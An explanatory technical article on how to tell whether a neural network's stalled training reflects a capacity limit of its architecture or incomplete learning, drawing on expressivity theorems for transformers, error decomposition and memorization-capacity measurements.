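# Telling capacity limits apart from incomplete learning in stalled models

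## What can bring a model's improvement to a halt?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training gradually changes the weights so that the network gets better at a task, but at some point its score stops improving, which researchers call a plateau. The model may have reached a capacity limit, meaning that with its architecture and size, no setting of its weights would do better. Or its learning may be incomplete, meaning that a better setting exists but training has not found it. Forecasts depend on which explanation is right, because getting past a capacity limit requires a different model, whereas more time, other data or another training method may overcome incomplete learning. A developer who argues that a system is safe because it cannot do some harmful thing also needs to know which case applies.

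A model that lacks the capacity for a task can stall at the same accuracy as one that has not finished learning it. Both can happen with parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, where guessing is right half the time. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that a single-layer transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all current language models) cannot compute parity at every length, whatever its weights. Their bound implies that its accuracy falls towards one half on long random strings. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a simpler network on a variant where it had to learn which bits to count. The network was wide enough to represent the solution for every possible choice of bits, but at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing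 within any reasonable training time. Accuracy would therefore be near 50% in both cases, even though the second network could solve its task with different weights.

Theorists use "expressivity" to mean the set of functions an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. They use "learnability" to mean whether a given training method finds such a setting with a feasible amount of data and time.

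### Weights, training and the forward pass

The architecture fixes the form of the calculation, meaning how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect. The weights fill in the numbers. To choose them, researchers define a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones, and then reduce it by gradient descent. Each step computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves the weights a little way downhill:

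new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the average loss on the training examples)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the weights start from random values, so two runs of the same architecture with different random seeds can end with different weights. Each step depends only on the slope at the current weights, which may not reflect a good setting far away. Researchers keep some examples out of training, and the score on this held-out data indicates whether the network has learned something general or only the examples it saw.

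A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and usually adds a positional encoding that marks the token's position in the text. In each layer, attention first lets every position gather information from others. The layer computes a relevance score for each pair of positions, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses these proportions as weights in an average. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

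A forward pass, one run through all of a model's layers, has a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question. A model can take more steps by writing out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its answer, because each token it writes brings another forward pass that can build on the earlier ones. In theory, enough such steps let a transformer simulate any computation. In practice, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, gave five pretrained language models a suite of simple computational tasks with reasoning switched off, and the models struggled with most of them as the inputs grew. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the settings up to the longest inputs tried. A claim that a model "cannot" do something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the model gets one forward pass or many.

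### Three gaps between a model and the best possible predictor

The standard way to divide up a model's shortfall comes from Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Write E(f) for the expected loss of a predictor f over all the examples that might turn up, not merely those in the training set. Four predictors matter:

- f₀, the best possible predictor of any kind
- f₁, the best predictor that the architecture can express
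- f₂, the predictor, among those the architecture can express, that fits the training examples best
- f₃, the predictor that training actually delivered

The excess loss of the trained model is then a sum of three differences, each averaged over the random draw of the training set:

E(f₃) − E(f₀) = [E(f₁) − E(f₀)] + [E(f₂) − E(f₁)] + [E(f₃) − E(f₂)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which remains even with the best possible weights for this architecture. The second is the estimation error, which arises because a finite set of examples doesn't fully represent the rest of the data. The third is the optimization error, which remains because training stopped short of the best fit. A capacity limit is a large approximation error. Incomplete learning covers the other two, since in both cases a better setting of the same weights exists.

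These terms trade off against each other. A bigger family of functions lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, which more examples bring down again. Lowering the optimization error takes computing time. Bottou and Bousquet point out that when computing time is the scarce resource, it can be better to fit the data less exactly and process more examples. Accepting some optimization error is therefore sensible, and a developer who leaves a model undertrained has not necessarily made a mistake.

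SpamLang, a toy language in which every text repeats a single symbol, shows the optimization error almost in isolation. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) showed that hand-picked weights can bring a transformer's loss arbitrarily close to zero for any number of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 106 million weights (excluding those that encode the symbols) on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With small vocabularies, it learned the pattern with most learning rates. With the largest, it failed at every learning rate they tried, although each symbol appeared about 300 times in the training data. A sample from one of these failed models repeats a symbol for a few steps and then switches to other symbols.

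Outside such toy examples, the three terms are hard to measure because nobody knows f₀ or f₁ for a real task. Researchers also disagree somewhat about where to measure the third. Bottou and Bousquet measure it over all possible examples, where it can be negative because a looser fit sometimes predicts new cases better. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures it on the training set, as the loss that training reached minus the lowest loss the architecture could reach. With this definition, the three errors add up to an upper bound on the excess loss rather than its exact value. The advantage is that anyone with the training data can compute one of the two losses, the one that training reached.

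### Flat scores with other causes

Attributing a stall to either limited capacity or incomplete learning assumes that the training examples are correct, that the test measures the task, and that whoever runs the model prompts it properly. Each assumption fails often enough to be a separate cause of plateaus.

Wrong training labels can halt a model's improvement in a way that looks much like an architectural limit. Word sense disambiguation is the task of picking the dictionary sense in which a text uses a word, such as the "bank" of a river. For years the strongest systems scored between 79% and 83% on the usual test despite their different designs, so the architecture seemed to be the limit. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, used recent language models to relabel the 226,036 training instances and retrained three of the old systems without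 changing their designs. All three scored several points higher on test sets that had not been relabelled. Architecture still mattered, however. When the same team also trained a more modern design, better labels and better architecture contributed about equally to the improvement.

Faulty answer keys and automatic graders can hold a score down in the same way. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review questions on which a grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 supposed errors were faults of the grader or the question. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6·P/18, which is the same value. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%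 after the review. These two scores should be compared with caution because the reviewers removed 86 of the 202 questions.

Scores can also stop rising because the benchmark is saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score it allows. If the models are indistinguishable well below that score, they call it stagnation, which may be due to the models, noise or an insensitive test. Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth model with the statistical uncertainty of their scores, and it was high or very high for 29 of 60 benchmarks. I would not rely on the exact count, because it depends on how the index treats test size. The index uses the square root of the number of test items to stop very large test sets from dominating.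 Using the full number leaves the ranking of benchmarks much the same, but only 18% of them stay in the same band.

Too little data causes estimation error, but on a chart the resulting plateau looks like any other. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers to look up several entries in a list and combine them. Within their budget, the models learned to do this only for lists of up to 16 to 64 entries, but the trend with more examples suggested that they could learn longer lists too.

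Poor prompting can be fixed without retraining. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tests whether language models ask a clarifying question when a request is vague. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, did so 1.6% of the time. Adding one instruction raised this to 38.4% with the weights unchanged, so the low score mostly reflected a habit of answering straight away. The instruction did not make the model's questions more efficient at drawing out what the user wanted, which took further training.

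### Why one success outweighs many failures

A model has hit a capacity limit if no setting of its weights can do the task. If some setting can but training hasn't found it, the model's learning is incomplete. Finding one setting that works therefore rules out a capacity limit, but a failed training run rules out only the settings it passed through, which are a tiny fraction of those possible.

Any working example is an existence proof, meaning it shows that the architecture can do the task. Someone may set the weights by hand, as Godey and Artzi did for SpamLang, or find them with another training method. A rescue experiment looks for such an example by changing the training but not the architecture and checking whether a failing model then succeeds.

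Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if any one random seed succeeded, so their grading reflects the asymmetry between success and failure. In one test, they trained transformers to track nested brackets in strings of up to 32 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 256. They used 27 designs, combining three sizes with nine positional encodings, and trained each with five seeds. Only one of the 135 runs succeeded at every length, and with four seeds per design they could easily have missed it. That success shows that the design can do the task, so the failures of its other four seeds were due to incomplete learning. It doesn't show whether the other 26 designs can do the task, because changing the size or positional encoding changes the architecture.

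A success also proves capacity only for what the model did. A model that answers correctly after a long chain of thought may still be unable to answer in one forward pass. A large enough network can succeed on short inputs by storing every answer in a lookup table, without having a method that works on longer ones. The pass mark in these experiments was 90% of the way from chance to a perfect score on most tasks, so passing doesn't show that the design could reach 100%.

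Repeated failed runs are still some evidence of a capacity limit. The evidence is stronger if the training method nearly always finds solutions where they exist, but SpamLang shows that training can be unreliable even on tasks a child would find trivial. The evidence is also stronger if the runs differed from one another. Ten failures with the same data and learning rate may all have the same cause, in which case they are little more evidence than one failure.

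### Checking the fit to the training data

The easiest test, and the first to run, is to score the model on the examples it trained on. A poor held-out score can mean that the model hasn't fit its training data or that it has fit the data but doesn't generalize, and the training score shows which.

If a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, its architecture can represent a function that fits those examples, and optimization has found it. The likely problem is estimation error, and the obvious remedy is more or better data. Sometimes longer training is enough, as in grokking, where a model starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. But a good fit does not prove that the model has the capacity for the task itself, because a network may be able to memorize ten thousand answers even if no setting of its weights computes the rule behind them.

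If a model does badly even on its training examples, a shortage of data is not a sufficient explanation. The remaining candidates are approximation error and optimization error, which can't be told apart from the training score alone. Altabaa and colleagues found such a case when they trained a model to compute parity on strings of eight bits. With 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five seeds, which they interpreted as a barrier to optimization. The low accuracy isn't enough to support that interpretation, since a network unable to express parity would fit the data just as poorly. Stronger support comes from the small size of the problem. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so the training set repeated each one many times, and a four-layer transformer of width 256 ought to have ample room to store 256 answers.

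Few real tasks are small enough for that argument. Wrong labels also make a stall harder to interpret, because a model that has learned the true rule will score below 100% on a training set that contains mistakes. In language modeling, nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so even the best possible predictor has a loss above zero, and its value is unknown. When a language model's training loss levels off, it may be close to that value, to the lowest loss the model's architecture allows, or to neither.

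## Can it be proved that an architecture is unable to do a task?

A mathematical proof can establish a capacity limit for certain, unlike failed training runs, because it covers every setting of the weights. Theorists have proved such limits for some architectures and tasks, in results called expressivity theorems. Most of these theorems show that if inputs can be any length, a model with a fixed number of layers and a fixed width gets at least one input wrong, whatever its weights.

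A network can memorize the answers for short inputs, so the impossibility often appears only when inputs are too long for a model of that size. These proofs also count a single wrong answer as failure, so a model that provably cannot do a task might still score 99% on it.

### Why one layer cannot compute parity

The proof by Kozachinskiy and colleagues that one transformer layer cannot compute parity depends on how often a function's output changes when a single input bit changes. Take a function f that maps each string of n bits to 0 or 1. Its sensitivity at a string x is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes f(x). Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of that length:

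as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) × (sum of the sensitivities of f at all 2ⁿ strings)

Flipping any bit of an n-bit string changes whether the number of ones is odd or even. Parity therefore has sensitivity n at every string, so its average sensitivity is also n, the highest possible value. The majority function is 1 when more than half the bits are ones, and flipping one bit changes it only if the string is almost tied. Roughly 1/√n of all strings are that close, and each of them is sensitive at about half its positions, so the average sensitivity is around √n. For strings of 10,000 bits, the average sensitivity is 10,000 for parity and about 100 for majority.

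Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that any function computed by a one-layer transformer satisfies

as(f) ≤ √n × (log n)ᶜ, up to a constant factor

where c doesn't depend on n. The right-hand side grows more slowly than n. On long enough strings, a one-layer transformer must therefore have a lower average sensitivity than parity, so it cannot be computing parity. The bound is close to the best possible, since one layer with a single attention head can compute majority.

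The bound holds because a single layer combines the bits in a simple way. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which is one sum over positions divided by another. In the first layer, once the last bit is fixed, each term of these sums depends on only one earlier bit, so both sums are linear functions of the earlier bits. Because the feed-forward network and output matrix have a fixed size, the model's answer depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials whose degree doesn't grow with n. An earlier theorem by Kane limits how often the sign of such a polynomial can change when one bit flips. The argument fails for a second layer because each position may already hold information about all the others.

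For a small enough case, anyone can check the contradiction by hand. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, studied one attention layer without a feed-forward network. They proved that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits, at any width and any numerical precision. Consider one head and two bits. The model's answer depends on the sign of a score s, which has to be at least zero for even parity and negative for odd parity. The denominator of the average is always positive, so only the numerator matters. It is a constant, plus a term that depends on the first bit, plus a term that depends on the second. It follows that

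s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)

Parity requires the left side to be at least zero and the right side to be negative, which is impossible. With more heads the algebra is longer, but the same cancellation occurs whenever there are more bits than heads.

Adding a feed-forward network lets a one-layer transformer compute parity for inputs of any length only if the network can grow with the input. In *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, Hsu (2026) showed that if attention is followed by a ratio of two polynomials, the number of heads times the degree of those polynomials must be at least n/4 to compute parity, where n is the input length. If the network can grow, a single head is enough, because the head can compute the share of ones and a big enough network can turn that share into the right answer. A developer could thus build a one-layer model for any given length,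 but no single model would work for all lengths.

### Parity with more layers

Two layers are enough for parity, although the known constructions make unusual assumptions. Chiang and Cholak's 2022 construction uses the positional encoding i/n, the position divided by the length of the input. Language models usually process a text before its final length is fixed, so they can't use this encoding. A two-layer construction by Yang and colleagues from 2025 avoids that problem, but it uses hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, and it drops the small constant that normally prevents division by zero when a layer rescales its numbers. Gradient descent cannot train a model with these features in the standard way. Kozachinskiy and Steifer's three-layer construction from 2025 works only if every position can attend to every other, and they set no limit on the size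 of its positional encodings.

The newer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues removes all of these assumptions but uses four layers. The early layers produce a number that depends on how many ones the string contains, and a later layer uses this number to put nearly all of its attention on the position whose index equals the count. If the string contains 37 ones, the model attends to position 37. The positional encoding marks odd positions, so reading the marker there gives the parity. This only works if ones are a small share of the string, so the first layer splits the input into several sparser strings. Separate heads find the parities of these strings in parallel, and the last feed-forward network combines them.

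This existence proof covers fewer real models than it might seem to. The positional encoding is designed for the task, and a model with a different encoding has a different architecture. The construction also needs very precise arithmetic. Some of its encodings grow like the tenth power of the position, which is 10³⁰ at position 1,000, and the attention scores depend on small differences between such large numbers. Number formats with two or three significant digits, which are common in training, would lose those differences. If an ordinary four-layer model fails at parity on long strings, the construction doesn't show whether incomplete learning is the cause.

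### A limit on any fixed number of layers

Proofs about deeper transformers usually compare them with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the tasks that constant-depth circuits can do using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where each gate can read any number of inputs. The number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length n. Roughly, these are the tasks that can be done in a fixed number of rounds of parallel counting and comparing.

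A transformer's forward pass through a fixed number of layers takes a fixed number of parallel rounds. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that TC⁰ circuits can simulate this pass if the model's numbers have on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to numbers whose length is polynomial in n. Under these conditions, a single forward pass cannot do a task outside TC⁰ at every input length, whatever the weights. A particular model may also be unable to do a task in TC⁰, because the task may need more layers or width than the model has.

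TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing long numbers, as well as parity, since majority gates can count. But *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that transformers whose numbers keep the same number of bits however long the input is can only do tasks in AC⁰, the smaller class of constant-depth circuits without majority gates. Theorists showed in the 1980s that these circuits cannot compute parity, and neither result depends on unproved conjectures. So with fixed precision, no fixed number of layers is enough for parity at every length, and the four-layer construction works only because it lets precision grow.

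Many other claims about what transformers cannot do are conditional. Chiang gives the example of deciding whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true. This task is among the hardest in NC¹, a class of circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth can grow like log n. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no fixed-depth transformer can evaluate formulas of every length. Theorists often assume that it is larger, but this appears to have been unproven as of early December 2026.

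That could change soon, since AI systems have begun to settle major conjectures in complexity theory. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjectured limit on circuits that add and multiply. But conjectured limits can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The two companies' models refuted it in October 2026, as Voss (2026) reported in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. This had no practical effect, because Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. Still, anyone who bases a safety argument on a conjecture should state that the limit is unproven.

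Experiments show roughly where the limit falls for small models. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained transformers to combine a sequence of elements from A₅, a group with 60 elements that can represent rotations of an object. This is another of the hardest tasks in NC¹. In one forward pass, two-layer models tracked about 8 elements, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110. Training supplied the correct running result at every position, so a lack of feedback probably doesn't explain the failures. If the conjecture holds, the theory predicts that each depth has some limit, but these values are measurements, and better training might raise them.

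He and colleagues also tried a different group of 60 elements, A₄ × Z₅, for which a constant-depth circuit is known to exist. Four-layer models were right only a quarter of the time on sequences of 128 elements. They conclude that training didn't find the circuit. They may be right, but a transformer could need more than four layers to implement a constant-depth circuit, so I don't think the result rules out a capacity limit.

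### Connected points in a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. Graph connectivity is the task of saying which pairs of nodes have a path between them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) give an exact limit for this task on a simplified transformer, which stores each layer's output alongside the earlier ones instead of adding them together. The limit depends on the graph's diameter, which they define as the number of steps in the shortest path between the two connected nodes that are farthest apart. With L layers, the transformer can solve every graph of diameter up to 3ᴸ, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three.

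The number three comes from how attention works. The model receives the graph as a matrix A, with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked and a 1 for each node paired with itself. The nonzero entries of Aᵏ, the product of k copies of A, mark the pairs of nodes at most k steps apart. An attention layer uses its input three times, twice to compute the relevance scores and once in the average. One layer can therefore turn A into A³, and a second can turn A³ into A⁹.

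Ye and colleagues also proved that for any L-layer model of this type there is a graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1 that it gets wrong. The proof assumes that no weights are negative, so it doesn't cover every possible setting of the weights. Training results suggest that this assumption isn't crucial. When trained without any restriction on the weights, two-layer models were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. Standard two-layer transformers were also reliable only up to 9 steps.

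Ye and colleagues' most useful result for diagnosing a stall comes from training data that went beyond the limit. They trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs. But on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, they got almost none completely right, even though the longest path in such a graph has only nine steps. Adding layers and adjusting the training settings didn't help.

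The model failed on the chains because some of the random graphs in its training data had a diameter above nine. It could not connect the most distant nodes in these graphs by following links, so training also pushed it toward a shortcut of predicting a connection whenever both nodes had many links. The shortcut is often right on random graphs but fails on other kinds. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with diameters above nine from training, the same architecture learned to handle the chains and did better on graphs made of two separate, tightly linked groups.

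The rescue experiment succeeded, so the original failure on chains was incomplete learning. A capacity limit also contributed, because examples beyond the limit pushed training towards the shortcut. In further tests on the simplified transformer, a small share of such examples did little harm. Training only on data that was too easy also caused failure. One-layer models can handle diameters up to three, but they failed to generalize to diameter three when trained only on graphs of diameter two or less.

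### A network with an exactly known limit

For most networks, nobody can list which tasks are possible and then check whether training succeeds on exactly those. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, designed a network for which this is feasible. It receives two whole numbers, a and b, and has to compute a function of them modulo 97 (the remainder after division by 97). Each number is encoded as the angle of a point on a circle. Each hidden unit multiplies the two inputs by weights, adds the results and raises the sum to a fixed power k.

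Expanding that power with the binomial theorem shows what the network can compute. Its output is always a combination of k + 1 terms, which correspond to the functions

0a + kb, 1a + (k − 1)b, …, ka + 0b

For the simple sums in the experiment, the network can compute ma + nb only if m + n = k. With k = 2, it can compute a + b but not a + 2b. It cannot compute the product ab at any of the tested powers. Making the network wider doesn't help, because extra hidden units only contribute to the same k + 1 terms.

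Kam and colleagues tried 39 tasks with five values of k and three random seeds, 585 runs in total. The formula predicted that 510 would fail, and all of them did, staying at chance (about 1%) even on the training data. Of the 75 runs predicted to succeed, 74 did. The exception was one seed on a + 5b with k = 6. The model solved that task at every seed when training was extended to 8,000 steps and the size of the gradient was capped.

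The proof guaranteed the 510 failures, so they mainly confirm that the code matches the mathematics. The 74 successes are more informative because they show that gradient descent nearly always found a solution when one existed. A failed run in this network is therefore strong evidence of a capacity limit. The same inference would be a mistake for SpamLang, where training often failed even though a solution existed.

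Even here, the answer depends on what counts as part of the architecture. When Kam and colleagues let the network learn its own input encoding instead of using fixed points on a circle, it solved 38 of the 39 tasks for every value of k and every seed. The exception was ab, which they proved that no encoding could make solvable. A more ordinary network with a standard activation function fitted the training data for all 39 tasks, including ab.

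They also narrowed this more ordinary network by forcing its input through a bottleneck, and trained it to add numbers modulo 97. With a bottleneck of one or two units it couldn't fit the training data. With four or eight it fitted the data but didn't generalize within 50,000 steps, and with 16 or more it generalized after a delay. There is no formula for this network's limit, so it's unclear whether the networks with four or eight units were too narrow for the general rule or needed more time.

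### What the theorems leave open

A theorem about every input length may not rule anything out at the lengths people care about. In the one-layer parity bound, the proof gives no value for the exponent c. If c were 3, the bound for 10,000 bits would be about 78,000, using natural logarithms. Parity's average sensitivity at that length is only 10,000, so the bound would not rule out computing parity. Results with explicit numbers, such as the head count of Rajaraman and colleagues or the 3ᴸ limit for graphs, are much easier to apply to a particular model.

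Approximate success is a separate issue. For parity, low average sensitivity does rule it out on long strings. Pair up strings that differ in one bit. Their parities are different, so a model that gives both strings the same answer is right on exactly one of them. It can only beat 50% on pairs where its answer changes, and averaged over all bit positions the share of such pairs is as(f)/n. This gives

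accuracy ≤ 1/2 + as(f)/(2n)

A model with an average sensitivity of 100 on strings of 10,000 bits could be at most 50.5% accurate. Many other theorems show only that the model fails on at least one input. He and colleagues point out that a task can be outside TC⁰ even though a shallow circuit gets all but a vanishing share of inputs right. Showing that a model cannot do a harmful task usually requires a limit on its average success, which is harder to prove.

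Changing the setup can also make an impossible task possible. A change in numerical precision did this for parity, and a learned input encoding did it for most of the tasks in the study by Kam and colleagues. A proof that a solution exists does not mean that training will find it, which is one reason Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories against trained models.

The limits on a forward pass don't apply to a model that can write out intermediate steps. When He and colleagues trained small transformers to write the running result after every element of the A₅ task, the models were right every time on sequences of up to 128 elements. When the models wrote only every second result, or fewer, their accuracy was at chance. Accuracy also fell to chance when He and colleagues replaced the full chain with filler before the model answered, so the content of the steps was essential. How much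 current models can do without written steps matters for safety cases.

Outside tools weaken the conclusions further. A language model that can run code can use a one-line program to find the parity of a string far longer than it could handle in a single forward pass. An impossibility proof for the network alone would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to the network and the tool together.

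## How much can a network store, and how is the limit measured?

A network may be able to do all the computation a task requires and still lack room for the facts. Naming a country's capital takes almost no computation, but nobody can work out the answer from other facts, so the weights have to store it. Parity needs little storage, because a short rule gives the answer for all 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, far too many to store one by one. Impossibility proofs like those for parity concern computation. Storage has a separate limit, which researchers express in bits per parameter, where a parameter is any number that training adjusts.

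Looped transformers show most clearly that limits on storage and computation are separate. These models run through the same layers several times before answering, which adds computation without adding weights. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits of information per parameter when trained on invented biographies, whether they ran through their layers once or four times. But on nested arithmetic modulo 23 with 16 operations, a two-layer model got 8.4% of answers right with one pass through its layers and 96.3% with six.

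That experiment also contains a probable case of incomplete learning. With 24 operations, the looped two-layer model scored 78.0% and an ordinary 12-layer model scored only 34.8%. If the widths are equal, the 12-layer model could match the looped one by stacking six copies of its two layers, so its architecture shouldn't be the cause of the lower score.

### Random labels

To measure storage, researchers need training data that no rule can summarize. In the random-label method, they take a set of inputs, assign each input one of two labels at random, and train a network to reproduce the labels. Because nothing connects the inputs to the labels, the network can beat chance only by storing information about the individual examples.

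Suppose there are b labels with two possible values, and the network gets a share p of them right. The stored information is the mutual information between the true labels and the network's answers:

stored bits = b × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

A perfect score means the network has stored b bits, and a score of 50% means it has stored none. A network that gets 90% right has stored only 53% of the bits, because correcting its answers would still require knowing which 10% are wrong.

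For example, a million random binary labels contain a million bits. If a network can store at most five bits per parameter, it needs at least 1,000,000 / 5 = 200,000 parameters to get them all right. A network with 100,000 parameters could store 500,000 bits, which by the formula corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. When a network is too small to store all the labels, its accuracy therefore falls gradually as the number of labels grows.

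A network whose weights are 16-bit numbers cannot store more than 16 bits per parameter, however it is trained. With P weights, it has at most 2¹⁶ᴾ possible settings, and it needs a different setting for each set of labels it might have to reproduce. Experiments suggest that real networks store much less.

### Gated and plain recurrent networks

The figure of five bits comes from *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016). Recurrent networks, which were the usual choice for text before transformers, read their input one step at a time and keep a running summary in a set of hidden units. Some, such as the LSTM and the GRU, add gates, learned switches that control how much of the summary each step overwrites. LSTMs nearly always outperformed plain recurrent networks in practice. This could have been because gates let a network represent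 more, or because they made it easier to train.

Collins and colleagues compared six architectures: a plain network, a variant with special starting weights (the IRNN), the LSTM, the GRU and two new gated designs. An automatic tuner chose settings such as the learning rate, trained the network to completion and used the result to choose the next settings. In the storage experiment, it also chose the number of random labels to maximize the number of bits stored. Each combination of task, architecture, depth and size typically took many hundreds to several thousand training runs.

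Storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Every architecture stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5. Plain networks stored slightly more than gated ones of the same size. The IRNN stored the least, roughly 3.5 bits per parameter, apparently because it used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Other designs stored about the same amount when restricted to ReLU.

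The architectures differed much more in how easily they learned. One-layer plain networks eventually solved two hard tasks, counting brackets in several parallel streams and adding numbers written as text, but they needed far more tuning than gated networks. With more layers, only gated networks solved the tasks. Collins and colleagues tried 1,000 random settings for each architecture on the bracket task. With eight layers, training broke down in 18.7% of the plain network's runs and 4.0% of the LSTM's.

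These results suggest that gated networks succeed because they are easier to train, rather than because they can store more. Earlier comparisons had often matched networks by their number of hidden units, which favors the LSTM because it has about four times as many weights per unit as a plain network. When Collins and colleagues matched the number of parameters instead, all the architectures predicted Wikipedia text almost equally well. So if a plain recurrent network falls behind an LSTM with the same number of parameters, limited storage is unlikely to be the reason. Gates may still help with some computations, but the experiments showed no sign of it.

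### Image classifiers that memorize noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used random labels to test whether ordinary image classifiers have the capacity to memorize their training sets. An Inception network with 1.65 million parameters fitted random labels for all 50,000 training images in CIFAR10. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger version fitted 95.2% of the random labels with its training settings unchanged.

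This experiment confirms that a network can reach a perfect training score by memorization alone, but it doesn't show where the limit lies. A random label from ten classes contains about 3.3 bits, so the CIFAR10 network stored about 166,000 bits, or only 0.1 bits per parameter.

Zhang and colleagues also found a stall that was not caused by limited capacity. AlexNet, an older classifier, fitted 99.82% of the random CIFAR10 labels in ordinary training, but it failed to converge on them with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the penalty must have prevented training from reaching a solution that existed.

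### Estimates for language models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of transformers in *How much do language models memorize?*, using random text instead of random labels. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each sequence 704. A model that gives a sequence probability q can compress it to −log₂ q bits, and any saving compared with 704 must come from information in the weights. They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each model's total storage rose with the number of sequences and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

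Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier measured 2 bits per parameter using facts instead of random text. They invented people and randomly chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, a total of about 47 bits per person. Models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, mostly in varied wording, but only 1 bit per parameter after seeing it 100 times.

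The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit by which a model compresses an exact sequence, and their models had nothing else to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and attributes, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. Facts learned this way are also more useful, because a model can retrieve them to answer questions.

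Longer training raises the figure too. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-text measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the total was still rising slowly. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, enough for more than 50,000 passes through a dataset just large enough to fill one of their larger models. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 exposures would add much, so the difference between what they count and what Morris and colleagues count probably matters more than training length.

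Numerical precision explains little. When Morris and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, storage rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Some estimates are much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports only 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers that had to learn one random label for each four-token input. It's unclear how much of the difference is due to the task and how much to the training. Anyone who needs a figure for a particular model should measure it on the same architecture, with the same training method, instead of using a published one.

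### Why measured capacity is a lower bound

All these measurements depend on gradient descent, which may miss weights that would store more. The true capacity of a 16-bit transformer like those Morris and colleagues tested could therefore be anywhere from about 3.6 bits per parameter to 16, the most a 16-bit parameter can hold.

For a few simple networks, theorists can calculate how much the best possible weights would store. A single-layer network called a perceptron can store two random binary labels per weight, and training can reach that limit. Its solutions form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so training doesn't get stuck.

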